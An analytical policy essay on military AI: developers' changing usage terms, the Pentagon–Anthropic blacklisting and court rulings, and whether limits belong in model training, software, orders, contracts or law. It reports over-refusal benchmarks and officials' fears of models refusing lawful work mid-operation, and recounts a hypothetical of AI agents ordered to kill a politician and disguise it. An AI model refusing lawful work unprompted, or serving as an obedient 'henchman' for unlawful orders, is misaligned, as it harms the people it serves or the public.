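Engineers can correct every copy of a piece of software at once, whereas retraining an army takes months. A force with good records can also quickly identify the people a fault has harmed and offer them the kind of targeted help that won back support in Afghanistan. Both advantages depend on someone investigating the first few deaths. A military that removes its reviewers and cuts the staff who investigate civilian harm may not discover the fault until journalists report it.

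### What inquiries have established so far

No official inquiry appears to have published a finding that AI-assisted targeting caused specific civilian deaths in 2025 or 2026. The Pentagon has not released its findings on the Minab school strike, and the drone crash that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is not evidence of mistaken targeting.

In August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters in Gaza as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters would be 17% of the dead. The Israeli military disputed the figures, and the true share would be higher if many fighters were killed but never identified. The database also does not show which strikes began with a suggestion from software such as Lavender, so we can't use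 it to judge whether people working without such tools would have killed fewer civilians.

To connect a death to a targeting aid, investigators need to know what the software proposed, which data it used, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. Militaries hold those records and have published almost none of them.

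## Finding out why AI developers changed their military-use terms

Militaries keep most of their targeting records secret, but AI developers publish many of their usage terms. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all began allowing more military use. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic go further, Anthropic refused, and two federal courts reached opposite results. These changes support the claim that war forces constraints off AI only if the companies acted because soldiers needed something the old terms denied them, and not because of China, money, competing suppliers or political pressure.

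### What four companies changed

| | Earlier wording | What the company dropped | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | The ban on military use | A ban on using its services to "develop or use weapons" or to injure people |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | The same general policy for government and other customers | For selected agencies, limits on analysing foreign intelligence | Bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations |
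| Meta, November 2024 | No military use of its Llama models | The ban for US national security agencies and their contractors | The ban for most other users |
| Google, February 2025 | A list of things it would not build, including weapons and some surveillance tools | The whole list | A promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights |

**OpenAI's** old terms barred armies from using its models for anything, even scheduling truck repairs. The new terms allowed such uses but still banned using the models to design a bomb. OpenAI said it wanted simpler rules, and that the old ones had left it unclear whether it could work with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on cybersecurity tools. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on systems that defend against drones, so it evidently didn't think the remaining ban on weapons covered them.

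**Anthropic** changed its models as well as its terms. Its 2024 exceptions allowed work such as uncovering covert influence campaigns, or warning of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov for national security customers, a set of models that refuse less often when they handle classified material. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. Either Anthropic had loosened its terms again since 2024, or it did not regard an authorised government attack as malicious.

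**Meta** cited competition with China as a reason for changing its terms. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, wrote that America and other democracies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama for military use. Anyone can download Llama, so Meta's ban on military use had mainly restrained people who chose to comply.

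**Google** made its promise in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven targeting aid. When Google dropped the promise, its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should win it. The promise covered what Google itself would build, so dropping it did not change any customer's contract.

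### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

The Pentagon's demand came before Hegseth's January directive. In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. According to Lin's order, the department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two restrictions, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

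On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. As Tillipman points out, he also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. She reads this as covering refusals and other technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

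Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

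Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next day, his under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

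### The reasons each side gave

Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He also objected to contract terms stricter than the law, which he said would give the company a veto over operations. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception, a delay that an officer with troops in danger could not accept.

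The Pentagon's other argument was about democracy. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not make them. Voters can replace a president who misuses AI, but not the head of a company.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two exceptions. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that it based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail. This objection could disappear as models improve. Its objection to mass surveillance is more lasting because it considers this a violation of fundamental rights, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also argued that Congress did not write existing law with AI in mind. For example, US agencies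 have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records on millions of people in ways no team of analysts could.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The evidence in the California case allows a check on the fear that Claude might fail during an operation:

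| How Claude might fail its users | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic switches it off or alters it during an operation | Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and the government stopped relying on this claim |
| Anthropic hides a change in a later version | This is conceivable, but the department tests each new model and decides when to install it |
| Claude refuses a request because of its training | This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model |
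| Anthropic enforces its usage terms | Anthropic cannot see the department's requests, so it would have to learn of a breach in some other way |

A refusal is the most realistic of these, because Anthropic also trains Claude Gov to behave in certain ways. But deleting the two contract terms, as the Pentagon demanded, would not have changed that training. Both terms had also applied throughout the Pentagon's work with Anthropic since 2024. During that time, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

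In one disputed incident, an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about the use of Claude in a real operation. Michael described this as questioning whether the use was proper. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use. A commander might reasonably find the question alarming, but the court's evidence does not show that it delayed the operation.

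### What OpenAI accepted instead

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI accepted any lawful use, and its published terms address surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Anthropic had wanted its contract to state the prohibitions directly.

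The two approaches differ most when people disagree about what the law allows. Anthropic's terms would have prohibited a fully autonomous weapon even if the Pentagon's lawyers approved it. Under OpenAI's terms, the Pentagon decides whether the weapon complies with Pentagon policy, and the company can object only afterwards. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed. That could matter once the Pentagon revises Directive 3000.09, but outsiders can't tell how it would work without seeing the full contract.

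Protests by users and employees soon led OpenAI to change the deal. On March 2 Altman announced new wording that bars the military from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. He also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" leaves a gap. If an analyst asks the system for everyone in contact with a foreign suspect and the answer includes 300 Americans, the Pentagon could say it had not intended to watch them.

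OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, where the company says it can monitor their use, update its safeguards and check that nobody crosses its limits. Tillipman thinks the government accepted the deal because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling the system during an operation. But a company that controls access and safeguards can interrupt an operation more easily than one that can't reach its model. If interruption had been the Pentagon's main worry, OpenAI's arrangement should have troubled it more than Anthropic's. This suggests the dispute was mostly about who interprets the limits.

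Less is public about what other suppliers accepted. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be Elon Musk's xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." This was a rival's prediction and does not show what xAI signed.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled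 2–1 against Anthropic.

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 procurement law for national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Was the risk credible? | No, the government had no concrete reason to expect sabotage | Yes, the Pentagon's fear was reasonable |
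| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, the government should have warned it first | Yes, given the urgency and its later chance to respond |

The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it. Lin held that this describes covert attacks, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not planning one. She did not accept the Pentagon's stated reasons, because the supply chain concern first appeared after the dispute became public and the memorandum supporting it cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael's friendly email the day after the designation also counted against the government. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional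 powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The 2018 law uses the word "manipulate" where the older law uses "subvert". Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies malice because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the same list. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed, saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Katsas considered it reasonable to fear that the company might make Claude refuse work the Pentagon regards as authorised. Military Times quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

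Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court's majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would break its terms. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticises this reasoning. It notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the court found a risk because Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply altered versions, which is true of any developer.

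Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company does not become a supply chain risk through "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In her view the 2018 law requires malicious intent, as the older one does.

The judgments conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. They disagree about motive. Lin saw the government's actions as punishment for public criticism, while the majority saw them as a response only to a failed negotiation. Lin relied partly on the officials' own posts, which attacked Anthropic's ideology and "arrogance" as well as its terms, and her account explains those posts better. The majority can fairly reply that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years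 without any penalty, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused the contract.

Both rulings were in force in November, so the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own contracts, but the government could not enforce Trump's wider ban or Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18, and the court had not yet ruled on it, according to Foretek (2026).

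### Should a supplier have a veto?

Neither court decided how far a company should be able to limit what a military does with its product. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. He accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that dislikes a model's limits can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

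Both positions allow Anthropic to refuse to sell Claude for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon to buy from someone else. They differ about a supplier that is already part of the military's systems. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude that the administration would use its legal powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Telling a military not to buy a model is useless once it depends on that model. A military can avoid this situation by agreeing on the limits before it installs a model and by keeping a second one ready.

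Supplier limits can also be badly chosen. A company might refuse to support missile defence because its staff, whom nobody elected, dislike a war. If four suppliers had four sets of rules, one system might accept an analyst's request while another rejected it. The terms can also cover more than the company intends. Unless the contract says otherwise, a ban on "autonomous weapons" could apply to a ship's automatic gun, which few people want to prohibit.

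However, "any lawful use" imposes fewer limits than it seems to. US law and policy do not ban lethal autonomous weapons, so the phrase removes Anthropic's limit without replacing it with a legal one. The officials who want to use the system are often the only people deciding at the time whether a use is lawful. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should answer these questions, because a contract binds only its parties and the public may never see its terms. A law would address Hegseth's objection about unelected executives better than a contract drafted by either side.

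Treating a supplier's limit as a security threat could affect other suppliers too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection is also a supply chain risk. Companies may respond by hiding their doubts about a product, even though commanders need to hear those doubts before relying on it. Military opinion on the Pentagon's position was divided, and former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

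### Which causes the evidence supports

The table rates how well documents and timing support each cause. "Some" means the cause is plausible and fits the facts but has little direct evidence.

| Change | Battlefield need | Rivalry with China | Revenue | Competing suppliers | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Weak | Weak | Some | Weak | Weak |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Some | Some | Some | Some | Weak |
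| Meta, 2024 | Weak | Strong | Weak | Some | Some |
| Google, 2025 | Weak | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| OpenAI's deal, 2026 | Weak | Weak | Some | Strong | Strong |
| Anthropic's concessions, 2025–26 | Weak | Weak | Some | Some | Strong |

The best support for **battlefield need** is the case of Claude Gov, because an intelligence analyst can't work with a model that refuses to read secret documents. But the problem there was usefulness, not speed in combat. None of the four companies said that its terms had caused an army to lose a fight. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" months before the war with Iran began, so that war cannot have caused the demand. Battlefield need also doesn't explain why the General Services Administration has since proposed a similar rule for the civilian agencies it buys for.

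Meta and Google gave **rivalry with China** as their reason. Companies have an incentive to say this, because a patriotic motive sounds better than a commercial one. The Reuters report makes the reason more convincing in Meta's case. However, Clegg was arguing about whose technology the world would use, and neither company claimed that China had removed human control from its weapons. Their statements therefore support the premise that rivals compete, but not that they drop their constraints.

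**Revenue** probably mattered to all of them except Meta, which gives Llama away. The Pentagon's direct payments were modest. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while the company estimated that the full set of government measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic had reason to give the court a high estimate, but a supplier clearly stood to lose much more from being blacklisted than from losing the contract. Refusing also had commercial benefits, since a boycott of OpenAI helped Claude reach first place in Apple's App Store.

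**Competition between suppliers** weakens any limit that only one of them keeps. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If each of the four had an independent 70% chance of keeping the same limit, the chance that all four would keep it is 24% (0.7⁴). Altman said he hoped that having the best models would make the government tolerate OpenAI's safeguards "even if our safety stack annoys them". The government blacklisted Anthropic even though it had such a model.

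**Political pressure** explains the events of 2026 best. Even according to the D.C. Circuit's account, the government excluded a supplier because it would not accept a contract term, and other suppliers could see the consequences of refusing. Political pressure explains the earlier changes less well. Meta announced its exemption the day before the 2024 election, and OpenAI and Anthropic had acted months earlier. President Biden had told national security agencies in October 2024 to adopt AI faster, which may have encouraged Meta, but he had not threatened anyone. Google acted two weeks after Trump took office, but the timing alone does not prove that he influenced the decision.

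The court cases gave the government a strong reason to produce an example of a military operation that failed because Claude refused to help. It may have examples that it could not publish because they are classified. The refusals it cited in the California case were at the CDC, a public health agency.

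## Choosing between limits in the model and limits in the chain of command

A military that keeps a limit still has to decide where to put it. A rule against attacking hospitals, for example, could be part of a model's training, a setting in its software, an officer's order or a clause in a contract. Different people would control the rule in each place, even if the wording were the same. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was only about limits in the contract.

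### Who can change a limit, and how quickly

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| | Who sets it | Who can change it | Time a change takes | How users learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The developer | The developer, by retraining | Weeks or months | By testing the model, or by meeting the refusal |
| Software permission | The developer or the military's engineers | Whoever controls the settings | Minutes to days | From the screen or the manual |
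| Order | A commander | That commander or a superior | Minutes to hours | By reading or hearing it |
| Contract term | The supplier and the military's buyers | Both, by agreement | Weeks or months | Often only if someone passes it on |
| Law | A legislature, or states by treaty | The same bodies | Months or years | From legal advisers and training |

Suppose enemy mortars are firing from the grounds of a hospital, and an officer asks a planning model for options to strike them. A hospital can lose its legal protection if the enemy fights from it and ignores a warning, though any attack must still be proportionate. If an order forbids such plans, the officer can ask the general who gave it for an exception. If a software setting blocks them, an engineer on duty may be able to change it. If the model refuses because of its training, nobody on the base can change that. If only a contract term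 forbids the request, the model will probably answer, and the officer may never know that she broke the term.

The Pentagon would probably have needed Anthropic's engineers to adapt Claude for military use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). A US official said OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to drop the guardrails they apply to ordinary users for Pentagon work. This dependence on the developer helps explain Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. In Reason's *Anthropic CEO Refuses Pentagon Demands To Remove Safeguards on Military AI* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said one part of the act lets the government directly command the production of goods.

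Some refusals come from filters that run alongside a model rather than the model itself. Filters are much easier to change than trained behaviour, so an officer whose request fails should first find out whether a filter or the model blocked it.

A buyer can also try to limit refusals by contract. Udinmwen's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (September 2026) describes documents showing such a request. The request was for "minimal refusal rates", a phrase OpenAI says was not in the signed contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026).

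A low refusal rate is a poor target because correct refusals raise the rate too. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are unlawful. One model refuses only those ten, a rate of 1%. Another answers all ten and refuses five lawful requests, a rate of 0.5%. A buyer who wants the lowest rate would choose the second model, even though it makes more errors of both kinds. The contract should set separate targets for lawful requests refused and unlawful requests answered.

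### How often models refuse legitimate requests

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues put 221 questions written by US Army veterans to 31 public models and recorded flat refusal rates of about 26% to 98%. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no refusals. The Virginia Tech team tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The model that refused most often refused nine questions, or 1.7%. GPT-5 Mini refused about 95% of the veterans' questions and none of Virginia Tech's.

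The choice of questions explains much of this gap. The veterans looked for common requests that a model might treat as unsafe, while the Virginia Tech team checked its questions by hand to avoid violent content. Picking a multiple-choice answer is also easier than writing out a tactic. Neither test measures how often a staff officer would get a refusal in a normal week. If 5% of a staff's requests resembled the veterans' and the rest resembled Virginia Tech's, GPT-5 Mini would refuse about 4.7% of all requests, or 19 out of 400 a day. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

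Wrong answers may be a bigger problem than refusals. The two most accurate models in the Virginia Tech test scored 95.4%, so each got roughly 24 of the 519 questions wrong. An officer who gets a refusal knows she has to look up the rule herself, but if the model confidently misstates the rule, she may act on it. Vague answers are also hard to notice. One model in EdgeRunner's test avoided the point in 21% of its answers without openly refusing.

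Models trained to refuse some requests also answer others that a developer might expect them to refuse. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the commercial models tested by Vals AI identified military targets when simply asked. A commander therefore can't treat one model's refusal as proof that a request is improper, or an answer as proof that the request is allowed.

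### Why a model may be the wrong place for a limit

Developers train most commercial models for civilians, who seldom have a lawful reason to ask how to attack someone, though soldiers often do. Johns and colleagues found that some models refused questions about weapons control status, the order that tells an air-defence crew how freely it may fire. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger the refusals. A crew member who asks about the order may be trying to avoid an unlawful shot, so a refusal could make a mistake more likely.

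The model also has only part of the context. If an analyst asks for every hospital within 2 km of a target, she may want to protect them or to hit them. Her colleagues know which, because they have read the order and attended the meetings. A developer could give the model the order too, but anyone who wanted to misuse the model could then forge one.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the limits are in the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) restates the principle, accepted by many governments, that accountability cannot pass to machines. If a captain wrongly withholds permission for a strike, the colonel can overrule him, ask for his reasons and replace him if they are bad. When a model wrongly refuses, the people who caused the refusal work for the developer, and they chose the model's training months earlier, knowing nothing about this battle. This is a serious defect for a commander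 who needs to predict what a system will do, even if refusals are rare.

Governments have also promised that people will control military AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'I'm afraid I can't do that'* points out that weapons that can refuse orders would conflict with this promise. Human control includes the power to give bad orders, and a machine that blocks them removes some of that control.

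### What a trained limit can do that an order can't

The same article describes an autonomous drone deep behind enemy lines that detects women and children near the vehicle it was sent to destroy. The drone has lost contact with its operator, so only a limit already on board can protect them.

A limit inside the model also keeps working when people are too busy to check. A reviewer with 1,000 plans to read in a day may barely glance at the last hundred. A model trained to refuse doesn't get tired, although it may miss the same kind of request every time. The limit also stays in place when the military copies the model to another network, where the staff may never have seen the contract or the original orders. But the protection lasts only until someone retrains the model, so it restrains a careless user much better than a determined government.

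The strongest reason for training limits into the model is that the order itself may be unlawful, and limits in the chain of command fail if the person at the top wants to break them. Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that constitutional protections depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". Fully autonomous weapons might remove that protection.

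A simple calculation supports his concern. Suppose an illegal plan needs 50 soldiers, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that none of them refuses is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the soldiers are replaced with 50 copies of one model that has the same 10% chance of refusing this kind of order, either all the copies refuse or none does, so the chance that none refuses is 90%. Real soldiers influence each other, so 0.5% is too low, but a plan that needs many people still gives them many chances to stop it.

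This is an argument for trained refusals only if a military has already replaced the people in its chain of command. Keeping some people there would restore part of the protection without changing the model.

### When a soldier must refuse

In March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley, the only soldier convicted, said he had been following orders. Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation* recounts that a military court held that an unlawful order excuses a soldier unless he knew it was unlawful or a man of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lawyers call an order that such a man would know to be unlawful "manifestly unlawful".

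This test requires little judgement from soldiers in ordinary cases. A private must refuse an order to shoot a bound prisoner, but if he is ordered to shell a building where the general expects two civilian deaths and a large military gain, he can normally assume that someone has weighed the deaths against the gain. An army could hardly function if every soldier made that judgement for himself.

Even the narrow duty often fails. In Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), Ellen Nohle proposes giving soldiers a legally protected right to refuse orders that break the constitutional or international limits on war. Part of her reasoning, as quoted in that post, is that ordinary people tend to obey even when no law requires them to. The human safeguard is therefore weaker than Amodei hopes, and the 10% in the example above may be too optimistic for some orders.

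Automation can make an unlawful order harder to recognise. Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* examines whether military personnel have to disobey unlawful orders that involve an autonomous system. An operator might be ordered to launch 20 drones at a set of coordinates. The launch looks routine because another officer entered the list of targets and the operator can't see it. If the list contains a refugee camp, the order still wouldn't be manifestly unlawful to the operator. Showing operators the target list would do more to help them fulfil their duty to refuse such orders than any change to the drone.

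In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard discuss whether a future robot should refuse orders that are manifestly unlawful, that otherwise breach the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement, or that seem immoral. These grounds require very different degrees of judgement. Rules of engagement can also change overnight, so a robot with an outdated version might refuse an order that its commander was entitled to give.

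### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should serve their users but refuse to break the law, even when ordered to. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman" and argue that the law should keep such agents out of sensitive government work. Older proposals would have required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability.

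The proposal to build limits into military AI illustrates the danger with a story set in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents find his travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and disguise the attack as the work of foreign hackers. Human officers would have had a duty to disobey, and might have feared prison if they obeyed. The threat of prison does not deter a machine, so the proposal builds the limit into the AI itself.

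*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal for law-following AI, notes that the proposal rests on the ordinary law of agency, under which an employee who breaks the law for an employer remains answerable for it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that before giving an AI agent power, governments should verify that it will obey the law even when someone tells it not to.

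But someone has to decide what the law means, and O'Keefe and colleagues list this among their own unsolved problems. If an agent relied on its own reading, it might reach conclusions that no court would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but courts never rule on many of the rules that bind a government, and they review few targeting decisions. If it followed the president's official interpretation, the president in the story could have her lawyers declare the killing lawful.

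Another problem with central control is that if one judge could change how every agent interpreted a law, one mistaken ruling would affect all of them at once. The four lawyers suggest sending disputes over interpretation to a panel of randomly chosen judges. That might work for pensions or prisons, but it would be too slow in battle.

Many laws are also hard to apply to machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when a person does them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI, and that much law depends on intent, which is hard to attribute to software. Proportionality is difficult too, because an agent would have to decide whether to accept the commander's estimate of the harm and the military advantage or form its own.

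Obeying the law would not replace every other limit either. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI may restrict its use more than the law does, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025). US law does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, so if Claude were limited only by the law, it could agree to control one, even though Anthropic's terms forbade that use.

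O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection may be that testing agents for lawfulness would slow down governments in adopting them. They are optimistic about solving this problem but have not yet done so. More than forty scholars worked on the research agenda at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) presents their ideas without claiming a consensus.

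False alarms would be common even with a good model, for the same reason that some of the aircraft Patriot labelled hostile were friendly. Suppose a staff makes 100,000 requests, of which ten are manifestly unlawful. The model refuses nine of those ten and wrongly refuses one in 1,000 of the rest. About 100 of its 109 refusals would then be mistakes. If every refusal were final, the staff would soon demand a model that never refused. If refused requests went instead to a military lawyer outside the requester's chain of command, the lawyer would have about 109 requests to read instead of 100,000, and could release the harmless ones within minutes.

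This arrangement would suit a planning staff. We think it is a better use of trained refusals than letting the model make the final decision, as long as the list of refused acts is short and includes only manifestly unlawful ones. Commanders and their lawyers should still decide disputed questions of proportionality.

### Allocating the limits of three systems

Training is suitable for a limit if no lawful order could require an exception and the model can recognise a breach from the request alone. Software is better for enforcing limits on anything a sensor or clock can measure. Orders suit limits that change from day to day or need judgement. Law is necessary when the government might want to break the limit.

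The table applies these tests to a language model that drafts plans, a controller that runs a ship's air-defence guns and missiles, and a drone that attacks vehicles beyond the range of its radio link.

| System | Limit | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assistant | It drafts no attacks on prisoners or on political opponents at home | Training and orders | No lawful order needs an exception |
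| | It can't send commands to weapons | Software | Without a connection, a bad plan can't fire anything |
| | A general approves all targets near a neutral border | Orders | The risk changes with the fighting |
| | Nobody uses it for mass surveillance of citizens | Law | The government may be the one that wants to |
| Air-defence controller | It fires only within set limits of speed, height and distance | Software | Radar can measure all three |
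| | Automatic mode is on only during raids | Orders | The captain knows when friendly aircraft are due |
| | Testers and lawyers review it before use | Law | A navy in a hurry may want to skip the review |
| Strike drone | It attacks only in a set area and before a set time | Software, locked at launch | No order can reach it without a link |
| | It attacks only the type of vehicle chosen for the mission | Orders, entered as a setting | The commander knows which type matters today |
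| | It makes no attack within 300 m of a hospital | Software and orders | The software has a map, and staff can check for new hospitals |

The air-defence controller has no trained refusals. In the earlier example, the ship had five seconds to spare against the fastest missile, and a refusal the crew did not expect could use up all five. The controller's tracking software may still need training to tell a missile from a bird, but that training does not change what the controller is allowed to shoot.

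The drone needs training for recognition too. Suppose it has learned to recognise people, and its commander sets it to break off if it sees more than two near the vehicle. It then turns away from the women and children because it is following his rule. He can read the rule before launch, test it and answer for it. This protects the civilians without giving the drone the power to refuse orders, at least in situations he foresaw.

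For the air-defence controller and the drone, commercial contract terms would add little, because the military can write these limits into the specification before it buys. A contract term could help with the planning assistant until a law covers surveillance. But Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, argues, like Tillipman, that contracts can't replace proper rules. She adds that Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, not a statute. The department can therefore loosen its own review of autonomous weapons, which is why the table assigns the controller's review to law.

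### A limit in two places

The ban on planning attacks against prisoners belongs both in the assistant's training and in the staff's orders, because either can fail. If an officer asks for such a plan and the model refuses, the chain of command has failed. The request will be in the log, and someone outside the officer's unit should investigate him. If the model drafts the plan and a second officer stops it, the training has failed. The plan and the rejection will be in the log, and the developer needs to retrain the model.

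If both the model and the chain of command fail to stop a forbidden plan, the log looks the same as it would for any other approved plan. A military can test for this failure by planting forbidden requests, much as it can plant wrong targets to test its reviewers. Johns and colleagues suggest adding a separate program that checks a model's output against military rules and passes doubtful cases to a person. Engineers could update this program without retraining the model, and its records would show which plans the model should have refused.

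Putting limits in both the model and the chain of command gives much more protection than putting them in one only if the two fail for different reasons. Suppose the drone's software misses a hospital once in 200 missions, and the staff misses one once in 100. If the errors are independent, both miss it once in 20,000 missions. But if the staff checks the target against the same map that the drone carries, both will miss a clinic that opened last week. Anyone reading the records afterwards would find that the drone had followed its map and the staff had checked the target. To prevent this, the order has to require the staff to check a different source, such as a photograph taken that day.
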